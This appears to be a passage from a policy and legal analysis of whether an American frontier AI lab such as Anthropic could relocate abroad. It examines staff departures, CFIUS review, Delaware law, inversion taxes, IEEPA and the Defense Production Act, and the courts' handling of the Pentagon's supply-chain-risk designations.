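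Automation weakens the staff's position further. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The government could control the second much more easily, because it knows how to pressure executives. Departing researchers would also give up more, since the systems doing the research would stay with the company. jhallard admits that nobody knows whether AI can replace the researchers whose judgment matters most.

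### What former employees have built

Staff have left frontier labs and built competitive new ones without taking the old labs' weights, but they did it in the United States. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus was beating OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. xAI started in 2023 with researchers from several leading labs and had a competitive model by early 2025. These cases count against a strict reading of Redwood Research's claim, because they suggest that experienced people with enough money and chips can catch up in two or three years.

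Money and chips aren't enough either. Meta had plenty of both and hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but jhallard noted in early 2026 that it still hadn't caught back up with the leading labs.

Mistral is the best-known test of this abroad. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, from Meta, founded it in Paris in 2023. All three had worked in their employers' Paris offices, so they didn't have to emigrate. Mistral came closest to the frontier in February 2024, when it released a model that it ranked second to GPT-4 among those available to software developers. Mensch said the model had cost less than €20 million to train.

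The leading American labs then began spending far more on each model. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a very large sum for a European start-up, but it trained its main December model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, where Anthropic runs its models, has more than 250 times as much computing power as those chips. Mistral has a real business and publishes useful models, but it has not kept up with the frontier.

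Other founders have avoided competing on scale. Two former Google researchers, David Ha and Llion Jones, helped found Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023, and it became known for combining existing models rather than training very large ones. In spring 2026 two newer ventures each raised more than $1 billion. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs in Paris to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn by trial and error instead of from human text. Both companies are too young to judge. At about $46 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion would buy roughly 22 megawatts of capacity, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's. They could reach the frontier only if their methods needed far less computing power than current ones, or if they raised much more money.

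Moonshot AI, in Beijing, has come closer. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Moonshot has raised more than $1 billion and that many American start-ups build on Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi series. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026. But Yang had a large domestic supply of engineers and investors, which most allied countries lack, and an American lab's staff could not easily follow him to China.

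### A few departures or a mass exit

No American or British authority stopped LeCun or Silver from starting companies in Europe. Senior people also often leave the labs without leaving the country. Parekh, for example, describes a steady exodus of OpenAI's biggest names in 2026.

A coordinated exit would be different because the government would see it as the loss of a lab. Redwood Research points out that moving hundreds or thousands of staff would take so much coordination that the press and the government would be almost certain to notice. Staff can organise quickly. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. But Microsoft already had the chips and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its offer didn't require anyone to emigrate. A new company in London would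 have to arrange visas, homes and schools for its recruits, and would probably need years to assemble comparable computing power.

If only the few most important people left, they might attract less attention. Two hundred researchers are less than 4 per cent of Anthropic's staff, so their departures over a year could look like ordinary turnover. Existing law gives the US government little basis for stopping individual researchers from leaving. The government would probably notice when they joined the same foreign company and that company tried to buy tens of thousands of American-designed chips, which is also when US export powers would apply.

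## Would a new owner, headquarters or place of incorporation be reviewed or taxed?

The United States has no general review of companies moving abroad, so an American lab wouldn't need a federal agency's approval just to take on a foreign parent company, head office or place of incorporation. The government would examine the deal if foreigners were buying the lab or gaining influence over it. It would also probably keep taxing the lab as an American company.

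### What CFIUS can examine

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that checks foreign investment for national security risks. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) describes its main job as reviewing mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreign person control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether through votes, board seats or a contract, and there is no fixed ownership percentage that defines it.

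CFIUS can also review some non-controlling investments, but only in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. A frontier lab would very probably qualify, since sensitive data includes health information about more than a million people, and people tell chatbots a lot about their health. Critical technology includes the emerging and foundational technologies that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817). The June letter to Anthropic relied partly on that section.

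CFIUS has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the process can take 120 days, or longer if the companies withdraw and refile. CFIUS can also open a case itself after a deal has closed. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017, and President Trump ordered it to sell in 2020.

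The president can suspend or prohibit a deal if there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer might harm national security and if no other law, apart from IEEPA (the emergency powers statute), gives him adequate power to deal with the risk. Courts can't review those findings, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that a company is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

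### A state fund, a board seat and a new parent

If a Gulf state's investment fund offered to buy an American lab and move it to Abu Dhabi, CFIUS would clearly have jurisdiction. The parties would have to file at least 30 days before closing, because filing is mandatory when an investor takes at least 25 per cent of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the investor. CFIUS could demand conditions, such as keeping the weights in America, or advise the president to stop the sale.

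Such a fund couldn't get control of Anthropic by buying shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the public's Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote together. The fund would have to buy just over half of them to reach even 25 per cent of the vote, and it would need the founders' cooperation to get a majority.

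Suppose a French insurer buys 3 per cent of a lab and gets the right to nominate a director. The insurer wouldn't control the lab, but CFIUS could review the investment because of the board right. If the insurer gave up that right and got no technical information or say in decisions, CFIUS would have no jurisdiction. The rules also exempt non-controlling stakes bought by certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so a qualifying British insurer could nominate a director without a review.

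The arrangement closest to an actual departure is a new foreign parent with the same owners. Lawyers would set up a British company, the lab's shareholders would swap their shares one for one for shares in it, and the Delaware company would become its subsidiary. CFIUS would then have to decide whether the British company was foreign. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign entity* (2020), a company organised under foreign law is a foreign entity if its principal place of business is outside the United States or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges, unless it can show that US nationals ultimately own most of its equity.

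The table applies that definition to a parent incorporated in Britain.

| Where managers run it | Main stock exchange | Can it prove majority US ownership? | Foreign entity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Nasdaq | No | No |
| San Francisco | London | No | Yes |
| London | Nasdaq | No | Yes |
| London | Nasdaq or London | Yes | No |

A lab that moved its managers to London could therefore stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if it could prove that its owners were mostly American. That could be hard for a large listed company to prove, because its shares belong to funds and other listed companies, which have foreign shareholders of their own. Even a parent that isn't a foreign entity counts as a foreign person if a foreigner controls it.

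Having many American shareholders may not keep a company from being treated as foreign. Broadcom traded on Nasdaq and had many American investors when it tried to buy its fellow chipmaker Qualcomm, but it was incorporated in Singapore, and CFIUS treated it as foreign. Broadcom began moving its legal home to the United States, and CFIUS ordered it to give notice before taking further steps. Trump prohibited the takeover in March 2018, before the move was complete.

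The law is poorly suited to reviewing a lab's departure. CFIUS clearly has power over a French insurer's seat on Anthropic's board, but it may have none over the company's leadership moving to London, which the US government might care about far more. Even if the new parent counted as foreign, the president would have to find that a company owned by the same Americans might now threaten national security. A lab could also move its executives or open a large research subsidiary abroad without any foreigner acquiring anything.

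If a host government asked for shares or a board seat in return for its support, CFIUS could have jurisdiction again. The deal would be an ordinary foreign investment as long as the lab still had a business in the United States.

### Investment going the other way

Since January 2025 the Treasury has also had rules on American investment abroad (*31 CFR Part 850*). They prohibit Americans from making some investments in companies tied to a "country of concern" and require them to report others. For example, an American may not invest in a Chinese company that is developing an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. The original rules named only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but a law Congress passed in December 2025 extends the list to Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few others.

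Britain and the EU countries are not on the list because the programme is meant to keep American money and expertise from helping adversaries build weapons and surveillance systems. An American pension fund could invest $10 billion in a lab that had moved to Paris without telling the Treasury, unless the lab had substantial Chinese ties. Adding France to the list would treat an ally as an adversary and affect American investment in every French AI and chip company.

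### Moving a Delaware company

Delaware law lets a corporation become a foreign company without dissolving. Under the Delaware Code's *Domestication of non-United States entities* and the sections that follow it, the board adopts a resolution naming the new country and gives every shareholder, including those without votes, at least 20 days' notice of a meeting. If holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote approve, the company files a certificate with the state and ceases to be a Delaware corporation. It can instead choose to exist in both places, but it would then remain under Delaware law.

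The statute treats the company as the same one after it becomes foreign, so it keeps its property and debts. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the roughly $900 billion it has promised them. It would also have to agree to be served in Delaware with lawsuits over obligations from before the move. The new country must also accept it as the same company. Singapore has done this since 2017, but Britain had no such procedure when an expert panel recommended one in 2024. A lab moving to London might therefore use a share swap, which also generally needs approval from the board and a majority of the votes.

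Delaware lets a foreign company that fears war, expropriation or nationalisation at home file papers in advance and then transfer its domicile to the state by sending a written message. The company can stay for as long as its managers think the emergency requires. A country that wanted to attract American labs could copy this law. A lab that filed early could then complete the legal move in a day, but moving its data centres would take as long as before.

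At Anthropic, the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, so it would probably decide a shareholder vote on moving. Lichtenberg reports that when most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, which would leave the decision to the public. The share also lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it for a period of 90 days.

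The Long-Term Benefit Trust could stop a move at the start, because it chooses most of the directors and the board has to act before the shareholders do. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a move would need either the support of the trust's directors or broad support among the staff. The notice requirement would also prevent Anthropic from holding the vote in secret, because Amazon and Google would receive the papers as holders of non-voting shares.

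Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors would have more freedom than those of an ordinary company to choose a move that cost shareholders money. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they can balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The directors could argue that leaving served the responsible development of AI, for instance because the home government was demanding dangerous uses of it. Shareholders could still sue over how the directors struck that balance. In a listed public benefit corporation, holders of $2 million worth of shares can bring such a case, and that would be a tiny fraction of Anthropic's shares.

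### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI's history as a charity is an obstacle to moving. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business and appoints its directors. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities and protect their assets, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring.

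California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was ready to sue, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that the company would not leave the state or sue it if he blocked the plan.

OpenAI's written promise is less strict than Altman's reported words. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the foundation and the business in California, subject to the directors' duties and the foundation's ability to advance its mission. The foundation's board could rely on that exception if it concluded that the mission required a move to Toronto.

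The foundation would have to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a headquarters outside California or to a change of control. The notice is valid only if it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the plan at the foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't give him an explicit veto, but he could ask a San Francisco court to enforce it, or he could use his existing powers over charitable assets. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without his consent.

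The foundation can itself stop a move, because the business needs its written approval to sell material assets or change its mission. Delaware's attorney general is to get advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California has secured the right to advance notice of a frontier lab's plans to move its headquarters, which federal investment law doesn't give Washington.

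### Why the tax bill would follow the lab

Congress wrote the main tax rule on departures, section 7874 of the tax code, after companies began moving their legal homes to places such as Bermuda while carrying on business in America as before. Tax lawyers call such a move an inversion. The rule depends on how much of the new foreign parent the company's old shareholders own because of their old shares:

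- At 80 per cent or more, the United States taxes the foreign parent as if it were American.
- At 60 per cent or more but less than 80, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the American company can't use losses and most credits to reduce the tax on moving assets out. Top executives may also owe a 20 per cent tax on their share-based pay.
- Below 60 per cent, the rule doesn't apply.

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a lab of that value made a new British company its parent and did nothing else, its old shareholders would own all of the parent, which would still be taxed as an American company. To bring their share below 80 per cent, the lab would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $437.5 billion. To bring it below 60 per cent, the foreign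 company would have to be worth more than about $1.17 trillion. Very few companies outside the United States are that large, among them the AI chip manufacturer TSMC.

Selling new shares to a foreign investor for cash wouldn't solve the tax problem, because the tax calculation generally leaves out shares issued for cash. The lab would need to merge with a real foreign business, and the more of the merged company foreigners owned, the harder it would be to avoid CFIUS review. Keeping the same American shareholders would make review easier to avoid but lead to the worst tax result.

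A company can avoid section 7874 at any ownership level if its group has substantial business in the new country, meaning at least 25 per cent of its employees, pay, physical assets and income. Anthropic has about 4 per cent of its staff in London. If it moved one of its 5 gigawatts of computing power to Britain, it would have about a fifth of its machines there, still short of 25 per cent.

The income test would be the hardest to pass, because the tax authorities place income where the customer is, not where the work is done. A lab with every researcher and chip in London would fail unless British customers supplied at least a quarter of its revenue, which is very unlikely for a company that sells worldwide. A lab could therefore move all its operations abroad and still be taxed as an American company.

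A lab moving to avoid seizure rather than taxes might accept remaining American for tax purposes. It would owe the 21 per cent federal tax on its profits, but the tax code wouldn't stop it from moving. The swap itself would usually be tax-free because the lab would still be treated as an American company.

Between 60 and 80 per cent, by contrast, American shareholders would usually owe tax on their gains when they swapped shares. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's founders each own about 240 million shares. Each founder's stake was worth $23.3 billion at the first day's closing price. If nearly all of that was gain, each would owe about $5.5 billion at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent, even without selling any shares.

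The Treasury can also tighten the rules while a company is still planning its move. In April 2016, two days after the Treasury published new restrictions, the American drug company Pfizer called off a $160 billion merger that would have moved its tax residence to Ireland.

### Sending the weights to a subsidiary

A lab might keep its American parent and transfer its weights, code and methods to a subsidiary in London. Another part of the tax code, section 367(d), treats such a transfer as a sale for yearly payments that depend on how much the property earns. The American parent owes tax on those payments even if the subsidiary never makes them. Since 2017 the section has also covered goodwill and "workforce in place", the value of having a trained team assembled.

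If the payments came to $20 billion a year, the parent would owe 21 per cent, or $4.2 billion, each year for as long as the property remained useful. If it instead sold all the property outright for $1 trillion, having already deducted the development costs, it would owe $210 billion. That is more than the $131.9 billion Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Nobody can reliably value a set of model weights, so the lab and the tax authorities would probably disagree about the price. Facebook valued the rights it transferred to an Irish subsidiary in 2010 at about $6.3 billion. The IRS argued they were worth about $20 billion, and in 2025 the US Tax Court put the value at roughly $7.8 billion. Model weights lose value much faster than a social network does, which would help the lab. It could leave an ageing model in America and have the London subsidiary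 pay to develop the next one, though the subsidiary would still owe the parent for any existing research it built on.

### What leaving would do to the lab's funding

A lab can move abroad and keep its American stock listing. The chip designer Arm has its headquarters in Cambridge, England, and trades on Nasdaq. Anthropic could do the same, but American regulators would keep some power over it. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's shares for ten days, and American investors would have to obey any orders from their government.

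Leaving the American market altogether would be much more expensive. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion in November and SpaceX's raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). London's largest IPO, by the mining company Glencore in 2011, raised about $10 billion. The largest anywhere outside the United States, by Saudi Aramco in 2019, raised about $29 billion.

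Anthropic's private funding has been American too. The four firms that led its $65 billion round before the listing, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, are all based in the United States. So are Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan, the banks that MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* names as working on the listing. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) lists two American companies, Google and Nvidia, and one foreign company, TSMC, among the investors that committed in advance to buy shares in the offering.

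No law stops these investors and banks from funding a lab in London, but they would want a higher return for the risk of a dispute with the US government. If that risk lowered Anthropic's value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $175 billion, more than twice what the company raised in its offering. Each extra percentage point of interest on the $46 billion needed for a gigawatt of computing power would cost $460 million a year. Banks might also be able to object to the move, because loan agreements often require the lender's consent before a borrower changes its place of incorporation or ownership.

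Anthropic could manage for a while without new American money. It has at most about $240 billion, including proceeds from the November share sales, some of which may have gone to existing shareholders instead. But replacing its 5 gigawatts of capacity abroad would take nearly all of that, and about $70 billion of its existing commitments falls due by September 2027.

OpenAI is in a weaker position because it is still raising money. It now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). First it wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both figures because investors showed less interest than it had expected. Leicht's argument about the timing of a listing therefore applies well to OpenAI, which would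 have to explain a move abroad to investors who are already hesitant.

Leicht suggests that allied countries could make up for their smaller capital markets by using sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and large established companies as anchor investors. Some of these have enough money to make a difference. But a fund that invested tens of billions would probably want a board seat, and as long as the lab still had a business in the United States, CFIUS could review the investment and the president could prohibit it.

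## Could a president block the departure, and would one?

No American law forbids an AI lab from moving abroad. A president who wanted to stop one would have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, mainly export controls and emergency economic sanctions. Anders Woodruff, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, argues that these powers are more than enough and that the government would probably use them. His argument is well supported on chips and money, but he overstated how clearly the law covered model weights. Whether the government would use these powers also depends on who is president.

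### Woodruff's argument

Woodruff first argues that a full exit would be conspicuous. Smugglers move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier lab would have to move millions, out of data centres that the government could easily monitor. He compares the news to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Politicians would demand action within days, partly for fear that other companies and investors might follow.

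The president could then act without a vote in Congress. Export rules would stop the chips from leaving the country, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would stop transactions such as payments to a foreign landlord or a transfer of shares. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would also be breaking the law, so the lab would have to organise its move almost alone.

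Woodruff thinks a lab that restarted abroad without its American assets would fall behind, partly because the US government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it. The lab might struggle even to pay salaries, because every major international bank wants to do business in the United States and so has a reason to comply with US pressure.

His last premise is that the White House, security officials, Congress and most of the public would support blocking a departure. As evidence, he cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and similar language about chips from the Biden administration.

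Woodruff concludes that a president could block a lab's exit much more easily than nationalise the lab, because taking ownership would require Congress. If he is right, a lab that feared seizure would have to leave before the threat became serious, because the government could block its exit long before it could take ownership.

The hardware part of this argument is convincing because the United States controls computing power and chip supply. IEEPA needs a closer look because apparently no president has ever used it to keep an American company in the country.

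### What IEEPA allows

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from outside the United States. The statute's text, as published by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), requires a new declaration for each new threat, so a president couldn't stop a lab by relying on an old emergency about Iran.

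The main powers are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, under which the president may block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national "has any interest". He must report to Congress immediately and explain the threat, but he doesn't need its approval.

The government could describe the required foreign threat as foreigners gaining control of American AI, even though an American company's unhappiness with its own government is a domestic matter. President George W. Bush set a precedent in August 2001, when the main export-control statute was about to lapse. He declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology was itself an emergency, and the Commerce Department ran its export controls on that basis until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. Courts have also been very reluctant to question whether an emergency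 is real.

The requirement that a foreigner have an interest in the property limits what a president could do before a lab starts to move. When Anthropic pays a power company in Texas, for example, perhaps no foreigner has an interest in the transaction. A president might point to the lab's foreign shareholders, but owning a few shares in a company is not the same as having an interest in everything it owns. Courts have sometimes read "interest" broadly, though. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners were meant to benefit from them.

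A departing lab would soon create the missing foreign interest itself by leasing a site in Norway, borrowing from a Gulf fund or swapping its shares for those of a new British parent. IEEPA is therefore better suited to blocking a move than to controlling a lab that stays at home.

Once the lab was foreign, the president could also put it on the Treasury's list of blocked persons. Americans anywhere in the world would then need a licence to deal with it, which includes working for it. IEEPA exempts ordinary travel, so a president couldn't use it to stop an American engineer from flying to London, but it doesn't exempt working for a blocked company once she arrives. In 2022 a federal judge sentenced Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, to more than five years in prison under IEEPA after he travelled to North Korea and gave a talk about cryptocurrency. The statute doesn't distinguish between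 allies and enemies, so it could also apply to Americans working for a British lab, though that is a far more sympathetic employer.

The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a data centre costing $46 billion, that would be $92 billion. People who wilfully break the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The U.S. Code also protects anyone who obeys an order in good faith from being sued for doing so, so Amazon could stop serving a blocked lab without paying damages for breach of contract.

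Under IEEPA, the president can confiscate property, rather than just freeze it, only when the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who had a part in the hostilities or attack. A lab whose accounts were frozen would still own the money, though that might be little help if it couldn't spend it. The limits on confiscation support Woodruff's comparison with nationalisation, as does *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

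### Could a lab call its weights information?

An exemption in IEEPA might protect model weights. The president may not use the statute to prohibit, even indirectly, the export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and artworks.

Courts have enforced the exemption against a president. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A federal judge in Washington blocked the first part of the ban hours before it was due to take effect, and a second judge, in Pennsylvania, blocked more of it a month later. Both thought the ban probably violated the exemption. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June directive says AI models are arguably informational materials too, which would make IEEPA an even weaker basis for controlling them than the export rules.

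But weights are less like a film than TikTok videos are, because their main use is to make a machine work. In its Iran sanctions, the Treasury already interprets the exemption as not covering exports of software subject to the export rules. The exemption also excludes materials controlled under two sections of an older export statute. Congress repealed those sections in 2018, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still has any effect. No court has decided how any of this applies to weights.

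A lab would gain little by winning the argument that its weights are informational material exempt from IEEPA. The president could use ordinary export controls for the weights, as the Commerce Department did in June, and still use IEEPA for everything else, since nobody could plausibly describe chips, a lease or a $10 billion loan as informational material.

### What the tariff ruling changed

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, is the most important recent ruling on IEEPA. Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, arguing that the power to "regulate" importation included the power to tax it. Six of the nine justices rejected that argument.

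Woodruff says in one line that the ruling doesn't affect his argument because tariffs are taxes rather than absolute restrictions. The majority reasoned similarly, noting that the statute lists nine things a president may do, including blocking and prohibiting, but never mentions tariffs. It described these powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An order forbidding an American lab to transfer its assets to a foreign company would fit that description well.

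Part of the opinion could still help a lab. Chief Justice Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic and political importance in vague statutory language. He said there was no exception for emergency statutes, and he treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff as a warning sign. A lab could make the same arguments against an order stopping a company worth more than a trillion dollars from moving abroad.

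But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. The three liberal justices thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case, and the three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs. A lab would also have a weaker argument than the importers did, because IEEPA expressly lets a president "prohibit" exports and transactions. The Supreme Court declined to say exactly how far the power to regulate imports extends, but its ruling leaves little uncertainty about a plain ban on a foreign transaction.

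### The Defense Production Act

In February, Hegseth threatened to use another statute against Anthropic, the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also direct scarce materials, services and facilities to defence uses and demand information from industry. President Biden used the power to demand information in 2023, when he ordered AI developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in 2025. A future president might use the same power to make a lab disclose its plans for moving.

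The Act doesn't let a president order a company to stay in the country. It once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

It is less clear whether the government could demand a changed product. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, or who wants something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on military use were usual terms, and that it had never sold a version of Claude without them. The penalties are also milder than IEEPA's, with a company's managers risking up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

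The Act could still hinder a lab that had already left. If the president required Nvidia to fill defence customers' orders first, a foreign lab would wait longer for chips even without an export ban. In 2021, Indian vaccine manufacturers complained that American priority orders had delayed their supplies in this way.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat was due to end on 30 September 2026, so anyone invoking these powers now would need to show that Congress had renewed them. The part of the Act that supports CFIUS reviews doesn't expire.

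### How the government punished Anthropic

On 27 February, when Hegseth's deadline ran out, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), written for government contractors, notes that neither man cited any legal authority.

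The Pentagon supplied the legal authority in letters dated 3 March. It had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). It made two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it had to challenge them in separate courts. One case went to a trial judge in San Francisco and the other directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

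The two courts disagreed from the start. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the Washington judges refused to pause the second, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the rulings left Anthropic without its Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

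Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The department could still lawfully choose another supplier.

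On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. The 2018 statute at issue covers the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system to disrupt its use. The majority thought Anthropic's built-in restrictions met this test because they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also argued over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing military operation. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

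Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations, but the practical result favours the Pentagon, which needs only one valid designation to exclude the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He noted that in three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

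The episode supports Woodruff's view that officials will stretch a statute to punish a lab. They applied a law about sabotage to a company that had openly refused to change a contract. Applying IEEPA to a lab that was transferring its assets abroad would be less of a stretch.

The designation is weaker evidence that a president would accept the consequences of ruining a lab. Anthropic lost military business, but its revenue grew many times over and it completed a record share sale while the designation was in force. The government also wanted Anthropic's products. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that officials were defending the label in May while trying to work out how to use Mythos against cyber threats. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon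 reaffirmed the designation in early June, but the Commerce Department lifted its own June directive within weeks in return for Anthropic's cooperation. A government that depends on a lab's products has a strong reason to stop the lab from leaving, but also a reason to bargain before doing it serious damage.

Congress doesn't uniformly support the president either. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence appropriation bill before Congress in July would forbid the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. Members who support the bill could still want to block a departure, since protecting a company's right to refuse a contract is different from helping it move to Paris.

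### Could the courts act in time?

Anthropic's two cases show how much a court's speed depends on the judge. Judge Lin blocked one designation 17 days after the company sued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule on the other, even though it had promised to work quickly, and that designation stayed in force throughout.

Importers had a similar experience with the tariffs. They won at every stage, starting in the trade court in May 2025, but the courts paused that ruling and a related one during the appeals. The government could therefore keep collecting the tariffs, and importers paid them for almost nine more months, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

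The harm from such a delay would depend on where the lab was when it sued. A lab still operating in the United States could keep training models and serving customers while it waited. It would lose time on its foreign site, and perhaps some staff who had expected to move, but it could survive a year of litigation.

A lab that had already left, and could no longer buy chips, would be in much more trouble. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the lab's share would fall by almost half in 200 days. It would also struggle to pay suppliers if banks refused its business. Some employees would probably take jobs elsewhere well before a judge ruled. Even if the lab won its case outright, the ruling might come too late to restore its position.

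The lab would therefore do better to get a ruling before it moved, but a lawsuit would reveal the lab's plans to the government. The government could then change the rules or declare an emergency while the case was pending. In an IEEPA case, it could also show the judge classified evidence that the lab's lawyers would never see.

### Objections and replies

Woodruff argues that the US government could reasonably stop an American lab from moving to an ally even though it has recently let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, a rival. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and tax revenue to the United States, he says, while a lab's departure takes them away. He adds that officials can defend the sales as a way of making other countries depend on American companies. They can also stop the sales later, but would find it hard to make a lab come back.

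The exemption for American companies in the November chip rule strengthens this reply. The administration was willing to let these companies build abroad as long as they stayed American, which is roughly the distinction Woodruff expected.

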